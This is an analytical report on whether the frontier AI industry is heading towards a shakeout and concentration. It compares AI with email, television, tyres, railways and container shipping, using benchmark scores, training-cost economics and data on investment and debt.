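Each of these studies used the public directory to find out who receives a domain's mail, but they counted different sets of domains.

| Study and date | Domains counted | Google | Microsoft | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 93,538 that stayed popular from 2017 to 2021 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 34.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | The same 93,538 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 39.3% |
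| Berezin, July 2026 | About 659,000 popular domains with email | 21.8% | 16.8% | 38.6% |
| Rob, May 2026 | 30.3 million domains with email | 12.0% | 9.6% | 21.6% |

The joint share did not necessarily fall between 2021 and 2026. Liu and colleagues counted only domains that stayed popular for four years, while Berezin's list is about seven times as long. Berezin also identifies providers mostly by the mail server's name, which can mislead because a company may give a server its own name even though Google runs it. Liu and colleagues also checked how the server identified itself when another computer connected. This may partly explain why they found far fewer organisations running their own servers, 7.9% in 2021. That proportion fell in both studies.

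*State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) reports the lowest joint share, 21.6%. It covers far more small websites, many of which use whatever email came with their web hosting. Adding the domains that get Microsoft's email through the hosting company GoDaddy raises the share to about 26%.

These figures are shares of domains, not of mailboxes or messages, so gmail.com counts the same as a florist's domain with one mailbox. Google and Microsoft probably handle a larger share of people's email than of domains. They don't have a monopoly on any of these measures, but no other company is close among popular domains. The next provider Berezin names, the security company Proofpoint, has 1.9%.

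In email, a shared protocol removed the operators' lock-in but did not prevent concentration among the companies that run the service. MCI could no longer keep customers by being the only way to reach other MCI customers. People who use a provider's domain are still partly locked in, since someone who leaves Gmail can't keep their gmail.com address. A company with its own domain can keep its addresses when it switches providers, and many have switched to Google or Microsoft.

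### Does AI have a shared protocol?

AI has some partial equivalents to email's open standard. Many AI developers have copied the format of OpenAI's programming interface, the rules other software follows to send requests to a model, so a program written for one company's model can often use another's after small changes. This resembles the IBM PC more than email, because one company designed the format and others copied it.

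The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a more deliberate attempt at a common standard. It connects AI applications to outside tools, such as a calendar or a company's database. The tool's owner writes one connector, and any application that supports MCP can use it. Connecting five applications to 100 tools therefore takes 105 pieces of work, one for each application and each tool, instead of up to 500 connectors. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation that December.

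Such standards make it easier to replace one model with another, but the customer still has to check that the new model does the job well. Two models can answer the same request quite differently, whereas any mail server should deliver a message unchanged. A common interface also doesn't reduce the cost of training a frontier model. If switching became very easy, customers might move to the best model more quickly, which would help whichever company could afford to build it.

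MCP also solves a different problem from SMTP. People who use Claude can already write to people who use ChatGPT, so neither company gains much by keeping its users apart. That could change if AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, begin to negotiate and trade with one another. Each agent would then be more useful the more agents it could reach, giving AI a direct network effect like email's. Google published a protocol for connecting agents, Agent2Agent, in April 2025. If one company ran 90% of the agents, it would have the same reason to refuse a connection as the email service with 900,000 users.

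## Does the frontier AI industry have the features that left earlier industries with few firms?

The number of frontier AI firms depends on how far a firm can be behind the best model and still count as one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score. It found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model seven points below the best is roughly six months behind.

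| Firm | Country | Best score, June 2026 | Months behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | United States | 161.0 | Less than 1 |
| Google | United States | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | United States | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | China | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | United States | 148.9 | 11 |

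Four firms were within six months of the best model, and at least nine were within a year. Each score could be wrong by several points, so the true six-month count might have been three or five.

Counting the firms above a fixed score gives a different result. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of firms scoring above 50 on its own index rose from two in early June to six by mid-July. Google was not one of the six. Yet in October *The State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), called the frontier a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In mid-November Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Firms release models at different times, so a strict count can miss a strong competitor for a few months, which makes a one-year limit better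 for detecting a shakeout.

Fourteen firms had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Passing a 19-month-old model is a much looser test than a one-year limit, so the difference between 14 and nine doesn't show that five firms left.

### Who has entered and who has left

Three of the nine firms, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, started in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Investors have kept funding newer firms. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both founded by former OpenAI executives, each raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a model. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. Mistral, the best-known European developer, raised €1.7 billion in 2025.

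Several firms left through an unusual kind of deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's founders and many of its researchers and pays to license its technology, but doesn't buy the start-up. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI in March 2024, Amazon with Adept that June and Google with Character.ai that August. Six months before the Microsoft deal, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) had listed Inflection among the leading developers.

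A list of mergers and bankruptcies would miss these exits or date them wrongly, and it could also include exits that never happened. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, but it had stopped building its own large models in 2024. xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX, as TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* reports, but the combined company still releases the Grok models. The television and tyre studies counted producers, and by that measure Character.ai left in 2024 and xAI hasn't left.

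Entry has roughly kept up with exit so far, but new tyre makers were also arriving in large numbers just before the tyre shakeout.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the lead from February 2024 to June 2026, and that the typical one kept it for about seven weeks. These figures count any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the rise is too small to be reliable.

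The leading firm has changed less often than the leading model. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led for nearly all of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, often by releasing a model that beat its own previous best. Google took the lead in March and November 2025 and lost it within a month both times. Every model that led by these scores came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Artificial Analysis's index ranked the firms differently, with xAI's Grok 4 leading in July 2025 and Anthropic leading from June 9, 2026.

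A rapidly changing lead is compatible with a small number of firms, as the disk-drive industry showed in the 1990s.

### Training costs and sales

Klepper attributed shakeouts to the advantage large firms get from spreading the cost of research over more sales. The cost of training an AI model can be spread in the same way, because it doesn't depend on how many people use the model. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, by an estimate that Vipra and Korinek cite. According to INET, training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2024, and many forecasters expected the cost to reach a billion within a few years.

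Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion training equally good models. Each charges $4 to process a million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure use, and spends $2 of that on computing. The larger developer processes 1,000 trillion tokens before its model goes out of date, so it earns $2 billion above its running costs and makes a profit of $1 billion. The smaller one processes 100 trillion tokens, earns $200 million above its running costs and loses $800 million. It would have to sell five times as much to break even.

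The time before a model goes out of date matters as much as the number of customers. If a competitor released a better model halfway through, the larger developer would sell only 500 trillion tokens and make no profit. A developer may have only months to earn back the cost of training a frontier model, whereas a television factory could produce sets for years.

How much this favours large developers depends on how training costs compare with running costs. Vipra and Korinek treat running a model as cheap, whereas Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that ChatGPT cost more to run each week than GPT-4 had cost to train. If most of a developer's money goes on running its models, spreading the training cost over more customers saves it relatively little. But published training costs usually leave out the trial runs before the final one, so the fixed cost is larger than those figures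 suggest.

### Is there a limit to spending on quality?

AI meets most of Sutton's four conditions for a growing market to have room for only a few firms.

AI developers have not yet reached the point where extra spending stops helping. They increased the computing power used to train frontier models about fourfold each year for 15 years, according to INET. Vipra and Korinek cite a projection that training one model would cost more than the output of the US economy by 2036 if the trends of the time continued. The growth has to slow before then, but rising costs could drive out many firms first.

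There is also some evidence that buyers will pay for quality. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $2.75 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and cost $1.04. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in a test by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32 per task and the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23. List prices don't show how many customers pay them, but Anthropic could hardly have earned $17 billion in a quarter if most customers chose the cheapest adequate model.

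The frontier AI industry only partly meets Sutton's condition that most of the cost lies in development, because better models often also cost more to run. That leaves room for cheaper, less capable models.

The products are close substitutes, because the same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. The companies do specialise somewhat. In July OpenAI led Artificial Analysis' ranking for programming while Anthropic led its general index, and in October Google led a ranking of the answers that people prefer, according to Benaich. But the gaps are small, and each of these companies competes in all three areas. AI developers therefore don't have the protection from rivals that laser makers had, since a surgical laser couldn't cut metal.

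### Network effects and switching

AI models have fairly weak network effects. The main one is that a developer can use its customers' conversations to improve its model, which may then attract more customers. Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor in 2023, while Azoulay and colleagues thought it was too early to tell.

Later events suggest that they were right to give it little weight. ChatGPT had by far the most users in 2023, but Anthropic and Google still produced better models at times. DeepSeek and Moonshot started with no users and produced models less than a year behind the best.

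Habit may matter more. INET points out that people get used to one AI system and have to learn how to use another. This might help explain why ChatGPT still leads among consumers even when other models score higher, though OpenAI's brand and free version probably help too.

Business customers can use several suppliers at once, so they don't have to buy the best model for every task. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 and cost $0.21 per task, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable 5. If a company could use Luna for nine tasks in ten and needed Fable 5 only for the tenth, it would pay an average of about $0.46 per task, and Anthropic would lose all but the hardest tenth of the company's work.

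This makes it easier for a firm without the best model to find customers, but the firm may have to compete for them with the leaders' cheaper models. OpenAI sold three versions of GPT-5.6, which scored 59, 55 and 51. The cheapest cost less per task than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with the same score.

### Who controls what AI developers need?

Azoulay and colleagues think that secrecy and patents alone won't keep competitors out for long, because researchers change jobs and ideas leak. They expect control of complementary assets to matter more, and list six:

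- computers for training
- the means to run a model for millions of users
- safety and governance procedures
- tests of performance
- training data
- feedback from users

Large technology companies already own several of these. Meta, for example, planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Google and Microsoft can put their models into browsers that people already use.

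Owning these assets has not been enough to put a company in the lead. Meta has the chips, the money and several apps with over a billion users, but in July 2026 its best model scored 51 and Anthropic's scored 60. The gap was wider in November, when Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a newer version of the index.

Start-ups have entered the industry without owning the computing infrastructure they need. OpenAI got computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic got it from Amazon and Google. Because the cloud companies compete with one another, a promising start-up refused by one can become a customer of another, which may also buy a stake in it. The argument that incumbents will ration access is stronger if computing power is scarce or the cloud companies stop competing for AI customers.

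Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, still expects the economics to favour companies that own their infrastructure, and considers Anthropic vulnerable because it sells only models. Anthropic's sales since then don't support this, but Gryc's argument applies when rival models become equally good, and Anthropic's models were ahead again by November.

Safety rules could also become a barrier to entry. Azoulay and colleagues compare them with the European Union's privacy law, GDPR, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. When the largest AI developers were debating a slowdown in September 2026, critics feared it would protect the leaders just as other firms were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The worry is reasonable, but the effect would depend on the rules. A limit on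 only the most advanced models would give followers time to close the gap.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. It later found that they were about four months behind in the first part of 2026. Both gaps are short, but these figures don't show either one closing.

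How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that on the Artificial Analysis index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's scores, a closed model had first reached that level about seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

Followers can catch up by reading published research, hiring a leader's staff or starting from an open-weight model. In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's Llama model, and within weeks university researchers had built improved versions. Azoulay and colleagues found that 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced by the end of that year came from Llama or its descendants.

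Followers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out only five weeks after Fable 5, which was unavailable for part of that time. Moonshot might have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but it's hard to see how they could account for the whole model.

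Fast copying doesn't necessarily prevent a shakeout, since small firms fail in Klepper's model even though they can copy last year's improvements for free. But copying reduces what a leader can earn from each advance. If followers caught up in weeks, even a large developer might not recover its training costs, and it would have reason to spend less or to hide its best models.

### Has AI moved towards monopoly?

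Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023 that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training several large models to do the same jobs duplicates the cost, so a single developer would be most efficient in terms of production alone. They expected strong competition among less capable models, which cost less to train and which more engineers know how to build.

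More developers then reached the frontier. OpenAI was the clear leader when Korinek and Vipra wrote their earlier paper, but a year later their research, summarised by INET, described fierce competition. OpenAI had cut the price of its models' output by 92% since GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs.

They still thought the market could tip towards one or a few firms, and their two findings are compatible. When firms with high fixed costs compete until the price only just covers running costs, none recovers what it spent on training. They can continue while investors cover the losses, but eventually some have to leave, and the survivors can raise prices. Low prices can therefore be a sign that an industry has more firms than it can support.

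So far the evidence favours a small group of leaders over a single one, which fits the oligopoly that Azoulay and colleagues predicted. They were less successful in predicting which firms would be in it, since OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups. But they allowed that new firms could end up in control if the most important assets turned out to be ones that nobody had yet identified.

### Can cheap and open models keep the market competitive?

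The main argument that AI won't end up with only a few firms is that customers can now get nearly the best quality at a much lower price, sometimes from a model that anyone can download. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis in July 2026, except those for DeepSeek, which Willison read off one of the company's charts.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
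| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 50 | about $0.03 |

DeepSeek's model cost about a hundredth as much per task as Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came within three points of Claude Fable 5. No European model scored 50 or higher in July, so the pressure on the leaders comes mostly from China and other American companies.

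The pressure also comes from closed models. In the middle of the table, those from OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all cost slightly less per task than GLM-5.2.

Even the size of the quality gap is uncertain. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, after changing the tests in its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same two models 43 and 55. The gap doubled although neither model had changed. Easier tests can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, because several models get nearly everything right.

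Prices at the frontier are also evidence that the best models aren't yet interchangeable. Nicolas cites an estimate that the price of a given level of quality falls about tenfold a year. But OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. A company selling a true commodity would lose its customers if it raised its price that much. Nicolas concludes that individual models are commodities but the companies that make them are not, because a company can stay ahead by releasing better models. That seems right, but only for a company that can afford the next model.

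Open-weight models are also a weak defence against concentration because their developers can't rely on selling access to pay for training. Anyone can run the models, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Azoulay and colleagues hoped that a "rogue" technology giant might release such models anyway to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind, which did release the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's records. Chinese companies have taken over the role of releasing open-weight models. Customers can keep using a model they have downloaded, but if new releases stopped, it would fall further and further behind the frontier.

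Open models therefore limit what the leading firms can charge for ordinary work, but they do less to keep many firms training frontier models.

### Which firms are like the radio makers of 1946?

Firms that had already trained large language models when ChatGPT came out are the closest equivalent in AI to the radio makers that went on to dominate television.

Google fits best. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2019 it contributed more papers than any other organisation to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to a count that Vipra and Korinek cite. It also had the computers and the customers. But OpenAI was first to turn the transformer into a popular product, and afterwards Google published its AI research less freely. RCA could afford to share its television designs because it earned royalties on its competitors' sets,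 but Google had no comparable income from other companies' chatbots.

Six of the nine firms within a year of the frontier in June 2026 had trained large language models before ChatGPT, and they took the first six places. Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI, which were founded after ChatGPT's release, took the last three. This ranking looked much like the television pattern, but it had changed a month later, when Moonshot ranked third among firms on the Artificial Analysis index and SpaceXAI fourth, ahead of Meta.

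The comparison also leaves out firms that had experience and fell behind. Baidu in China and Cohere in Canada trained large language models before ChatGPT, and neither is on the list. The television study was convincing because it followed every entrant, including those that failed, and a fair test in AI would have to do the same.

Experience probably protects AI firms less than it protected radio makers, because much of it is held by individual researchers, who can take it with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. A new firm can therefore start with years of experience if it can pay for the people and the computers.

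### Has a shakeout begun?

AI use is growing quickly, and no count yet shows a lasting fall in the number of developers. Some firms have left, others have replaced them, and the number with a model near the frontier rose in mid-2026. Most of the conditions for a shakeout are present, especially high fixed costs and spending on quality that has no obvious limit. Network effects are the main exception, but television had a severe shakeout without strong network effects among its manufacturers.

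The AI industry is also young. ChatGPT came out only four years ago. The number of television makers peaked about five years after sales took off, and the number of PC makers peaked 12 years after the Altair.

The best figure to watch for signs of a shakeout is the number of firms within a year of the frontier that stop training their own general models. In the tyre industry, a firm's chance of leaving was 7.6% a year before the shakeout and 19.7% during it. If nine AI firms faced the lower rate, about one would leave in two years, and the chance of four or more leaving would be only about 3%. At the higher rate, about three would leave in two years, and the chance of four or more would be about 40%. Four exits in two years, with no new firms taking their places, would therefore be good evidence that a shakeout had started, while one or two would be very weak evidence.

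This calculation assumes that firms leave independently, but a fall in investment could hit many at once. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could then absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways. Some of those rivals might keep their names and a few staff, as Inflection did, so tracking which firms still train models would reveal exits that a count of bankruptcies would miss.

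## Who kept the profits in earlier booms, and what would a bust do to AI?

A fall in investment could put several AI developers out of business even as people used AI more every year. People who argue about an "AI bubble" often fail to separate whether the technology will succeed, whether the firms that build it will survive, and whether their investors will profit.

Britain's railways in the 1840s were useful, but many of their investors lost money. They carried people and goods faster and more cheaply than anything else, and an index of railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845. Railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income. Then costs overran, revenue disappointed and credit tightened. By the end of the decade the index was about 65% below its peak, so even someone who bought in 1843 would have been down roughly 30%, leaving out dividends. The Croatian news site Advance uses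 the episode as a warning about AI, noting that the lines outlasted many of their original owners.

A successful technology can disappoint investors when its benefits go to someone else. Value capture is the share of a technology's economic benefit that a given group of firms keeps as profit. Suppose an AI model costs $10 to run and does a job that would otherwise cost a law firm $100. A developer with no rivals could charge $90 and keep $80. If several developers had equally good models, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $10, and the law firm would keep nearly all of the $90 saving.

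### Microprocessors and shipping containers

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, argued in Colossus in 2025 that most of AI's benefits will go to its customers. He borrowed four phases from the economist Carlota Perez, who studied how major technologies spread.

| Phase | What happens | Neumann's example from computing | Who tends to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irruption | Tinkerers and start-ups try out a technology with uncertain demand | The microprocessor and early PCs | The few investors who back the right firms |
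| Frenzy | Speculators rush in and firms build too much | The dot-com boom of the late 1990s | People who take big risks and sell before the crash |
| Synergy | Firms turn proven ideas into products for many more people | The years after the dot-com crash | Patient, selective investors |
| Maturity | Growth slows, and large firms absorb new inventions | Generative AI | Established firms and customers |

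Neumann thinks uncertainty protects new firms in the irruption phase. The New York Times mentioned personal computers only four times in 1976, the year Apple started. IBM and other established computer makers stayed out because their customers weren't asking for personal computers. Neumann thinks Apple would have failed if IBM had entered in 1979, and that it survived IBM's later entry only because it had raised $100 million by selling shares in 1980.

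The protection ended once investors saw the profits. One early backer of the disk-drive maker Seagate made 40 times his money when the company went public in 1981. Others then put about $270 million into disk drives over three years. By 1983 more than 70 companies were competing and their valuations had collapsed.

Container shipping had much less of this protection. In 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean launched a ship that carried freight in containers, which could move between ships, trucks and trains without anyone unpacking them. Everyone could see the savings, but most people expected unions, ports and regulators to stop him. Around 1965, when the idea began to look workable, every large shipping line entered the business.

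Containers carried less than 1% of trade in 1968, but shipping lines were already adding capacity quickly. Between 1967 and 1972, they and other buyers spent about $10 billion on container ships. For years the lines had more capacity than they could fill. They cut their rates, then merged or formed cartels.

Only two people clearly got rich from the early container shipping business, and both sold in 1969. The shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig had bought shares in McLean's company at $8.50 in 1965 and sold them for $50, a return of about 56% a year. McLean sold the company to the tobacco firm R.J. Reynolds, which made little from it. He later bought another shipping line and drove it into bankruptcy, so his timing had helped him more than his experience with containers.

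Retailers and manufacturers did better. The cost of sea freight began to drop sharply around 1980, and cheap shipping suited IKEA's flat-packed furniture. More reliable deliveries let Walmart hold less stock. Sears and Woolworth could use container ships too, but both declined. The companies that gained most were those whose whole business already depended on low prices.

Neumann's comparison holds only if surprise was the main thing that protected the PC makers, and it may not fully apply to AI. Shipping lines offered much the same container service as one another, whereas many customers pay extra for the best AI model. Seeing a change coming also doesn't guarantee a good response, since Google had a head start in research but let OpenAI launch the first popular chatbot.

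The phases are also hard to identify as they happen. The rush of money into AI looks like frenzy, but Neumann places AI in maturity, and container shipping had a rush of investment too. By his test, AI could start a new wave if anyone could build a model on a laptop and use it without permission. Open-weight models partly meet this test because people can adapt them freely, but nobody can train a frontier model on a laptop.

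### Neumann's forecast a year later

Neumann expected fierce competition and high costs to leave only a few AI developers, "each funded and owned by the largest tech companies". He thought it was already too late to invest in them, but earlier investors might get their money out when the developers merged.

A small group of leaders has emerged, but the predicted ownership by large technology companies has not. Those companies funded Anthropic, as Neumann said, but they did not acquire it. Since its listing in November, its early investors can look to the stock market instead of a merger to sell their shares.

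Neumann's claim was about profit, so revenue figures are of limited use in testing it. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, much more than a failing industry would, but a developer can have enormous sales and still spend everything it earns, plus its investors' money, on computers.

There is little sign yet of large gains to customers either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on American productivity still appears small, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This is only weak evidence against Neumann's view, because he expected a long delay. About 24 years passed between McLean's first container ship and the sharp drop in freight costs.

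### How often do booms end in a bust?

Warren and Gildea report that three in four construction booms ended in a bust. That count gives a starting estimate of how likely a bust is, which a single comparison with shipping can't provide. The booms they counted include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak, and a share that falls that far has to rise by 138% to recover.

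The three-in-four figure depends on what counts as a boom or a bust, and Warren and Gildea's summary gives no threshold for either. A low threshold for a bust would raise the figure by including falls that investors soon forgot. For example, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost more than half its market value in 2022 and then reached new highs. The figure could also be too high because buildouts that ended in a crash leave more of a record than those that ended quietly, so a search may miss more of the quiet ones.

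Warren and Gildea point out that AI shares two features with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. But in past busts, companies built ahead of paying customers, which Warren and Gildea think AI companies have not done so far. This should lower the three-in-four estimate, though it is hard to say by how much. If strong early demand were half as common among the booms that failed as among those that didn't, the odds would drop from three to one to 1.5 to one, or a 60% chance.

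Deutsche Bank studied how long investors in a new technology beat the rest of the stock market. 中财网's *200年股市研究警示* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that the bank examined 19 technological revolutions over more than two centuries and compared AI with the seven that involved information technology. In the median case, the shares' lead over the market peaked 5.42 years after the technology went on sale, and about half of that lead had gone by the tenth year.

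Shares can lose half their lead over the market without crashing. If they had done twice as well as the market at their peak, the first investors would still be 50% ahead of it by year ten, while someone who bought at the peak would be 25% behind.

The bank counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which puts the peak in spring 2028 if AI follows the median case. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, and counting from then would move the peak to late 2025. Because the study covers only seven cases and the start date is debatable, it is weak evidence for any particular peak year, but better evidence that buying late has usually paid less than buying early.

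### Bigger than the railroads?

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist, projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, which Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes as a larger share than in the railroad, highway and telecommunications booms. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, puts the railroads' share at 2.24%. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that companies already spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, more relative to GDP than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s.

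| Buildout | Share of the national economy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% at the peak | Advance |
| American railroads | 2.24% | Tiarsmith |
| AI, late 2026 | About 2.5% | Furman |
| AI, 2025 to 2032 | 3.63% a year (projected) | Brookings |

Most of the $10.3 trillion is still a forecast. It averages about $1.3 trillion a year, roughly 50% more than the current rate, and companies would spend less if a bust came first. Their plans do point to higher spending. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports estimates that the five biggest spenders will raise their capital spending from $755 billion in 2026 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. Vanguard, the investment company, finds that AI investment is generally climbing more steeply than investment in railroads, postwar car manufacturing or telecoms did.

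The buildout has added much less to the American economy than its size suggests. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. The extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to American GDP. The net gain was about 0.3%, or 0.6% once he included the effect of higher share prices on spending.

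### Are there enough paying customers?

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure brings in 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years, that revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or roughly 13% a quarter, reaching about 2.7 times its current level. Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales were recently growing by about 50% a quarter, though few companies keep that up for long.

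Other evidence suggests that demand is running ahead of supply. Carollo and colleagues report higher prices for memory chips and other goods that data centres need. *Understanding the AI Bubble* argues that the shortage of computing power for running models has worsened, partly because AI agents use so much of it. It adds that demand has room to grow because many developers still use older coding tools and some don't use coding agents at all. It concedes that providers may have to sell capacity at a loss if they build too much.

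High revenue is less reassuring if some of it comes from investors. *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (虎嗅网, 2026) summarises an essay by the investor Ruchir Sharma, who describes technology giants investing in AI companies that then buy the giants' services. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can report $10 billion in revenue even if the developer's customers have paid only $2 billion. The developer really uses the computers and the revenue is genuine, but it will stop when the investment stops.

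金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵！* (2026), a summary of Deutsche Bank's outlook for 2027, also questions whether some demand for computing really comes from end users. The 143% figure would be much stronger evidence if it counted only money from end users.

The scale of the spending is not good evidence of future demand either, because companies may be spending out of fear. Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the investment planned through 2027 would make sense if companies expected a boom that multiplied AI-sector productivity by about 2.7. They also warn that the five largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. But Deutsche Bank's historical study suggests that Microsoft, Amazon and Google may find it hard to stop spending even if returns fall, because they are protecting their existing businesses. The shipping lines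 of the 1960s had much the same motive.

### Why debt makes the industry fragile

Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, describes how AI financing has spread from venture capital to many other markets. If a company does badly, its venture investors have to accept the loss, but its lenders can still demand payment on a fixed date. Huxiu estimates that companies have issued more than $680 billion of AI-related bonds. Sharma expects leases and other obligations that don't appear as debt on company balance sheets to come to about $3 trillion over the next decade. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) also warns of debt structures that hide the real risk.

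The newer cloud companies look most exposed to a bust, because they have borrowed heavily and depend on a few large customers and chip suppliers. Suppose one of them owes its lenders $2.5 billion a year and takes in $3 billion a year from renting out its chips. If rents fell by a third, it would take in only $2 billion and miss its payments, even with every chip in use. Cloud companies can therefore fail even while demand keeps growing.

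Higher interest rates could start such a chain, and Deutsche Bank says large central banks have begun raising them again. Politics could also start one. In November 2026 Taiwan's stock market had its largest ever fall in points, which The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) links to uncertainty about American data-centre policy after the midterm elections. An index of chip makers fell 17% in one week that month. Huxiu says Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks, not far short of Gildea's median bust. But investors' losses don't yet mean that companies have cancelled data centres, and Deutsche Bank still expects AI investment to speed up global growth slightly in 2027.

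Economists disagree about how far the damage would spread. Furman's simulation implies that if the data-centre boom ended and the AI gains in share prices disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, well short of a recession. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is more worried. In its 2026 annual report, quoted by Fintech Brainfood, it warns that borrowers throughout the supply chain could struggle to pay their debts if the largest companies stopped building. It also warns, as quoted in New Left Review, that spillovers "could be larger than previous booms suggest".

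Hidden debt probably explains much of the difference. Furman says in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model handles the financial system poorly and can understate effects. His estimate is therefore more useful for judging what would happen if companies stopped building than for judging a credit crisis.

### What would be left?

After the crash of 1873, more than 100 American railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to Tiarsmith. The telecoms bust was better for later businesses. Companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and Neumann credits the cheap leftover capacity with helping internet firms expand. Investors had paid for the fibre, but later companies got most of the benefit. EconoFact notes that earlier technologies went through busts even when they eventually succeeded.

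AI has already had smaller busts. Huxiu found that over two years, funding fell by 67% for computer-vision companies and by 86% for business-automation companies, but private investment in AI as a whole never stayed at half its previous level for long. Investors moved to the next kind of AI, and other firms absorbed most of the failed companies. That pattern may not hold next time, because AI companies now receive 82.7% of American venture capital. Much of AI's funding also comes from lenders, who may be less willing to move to the next kind of AI.

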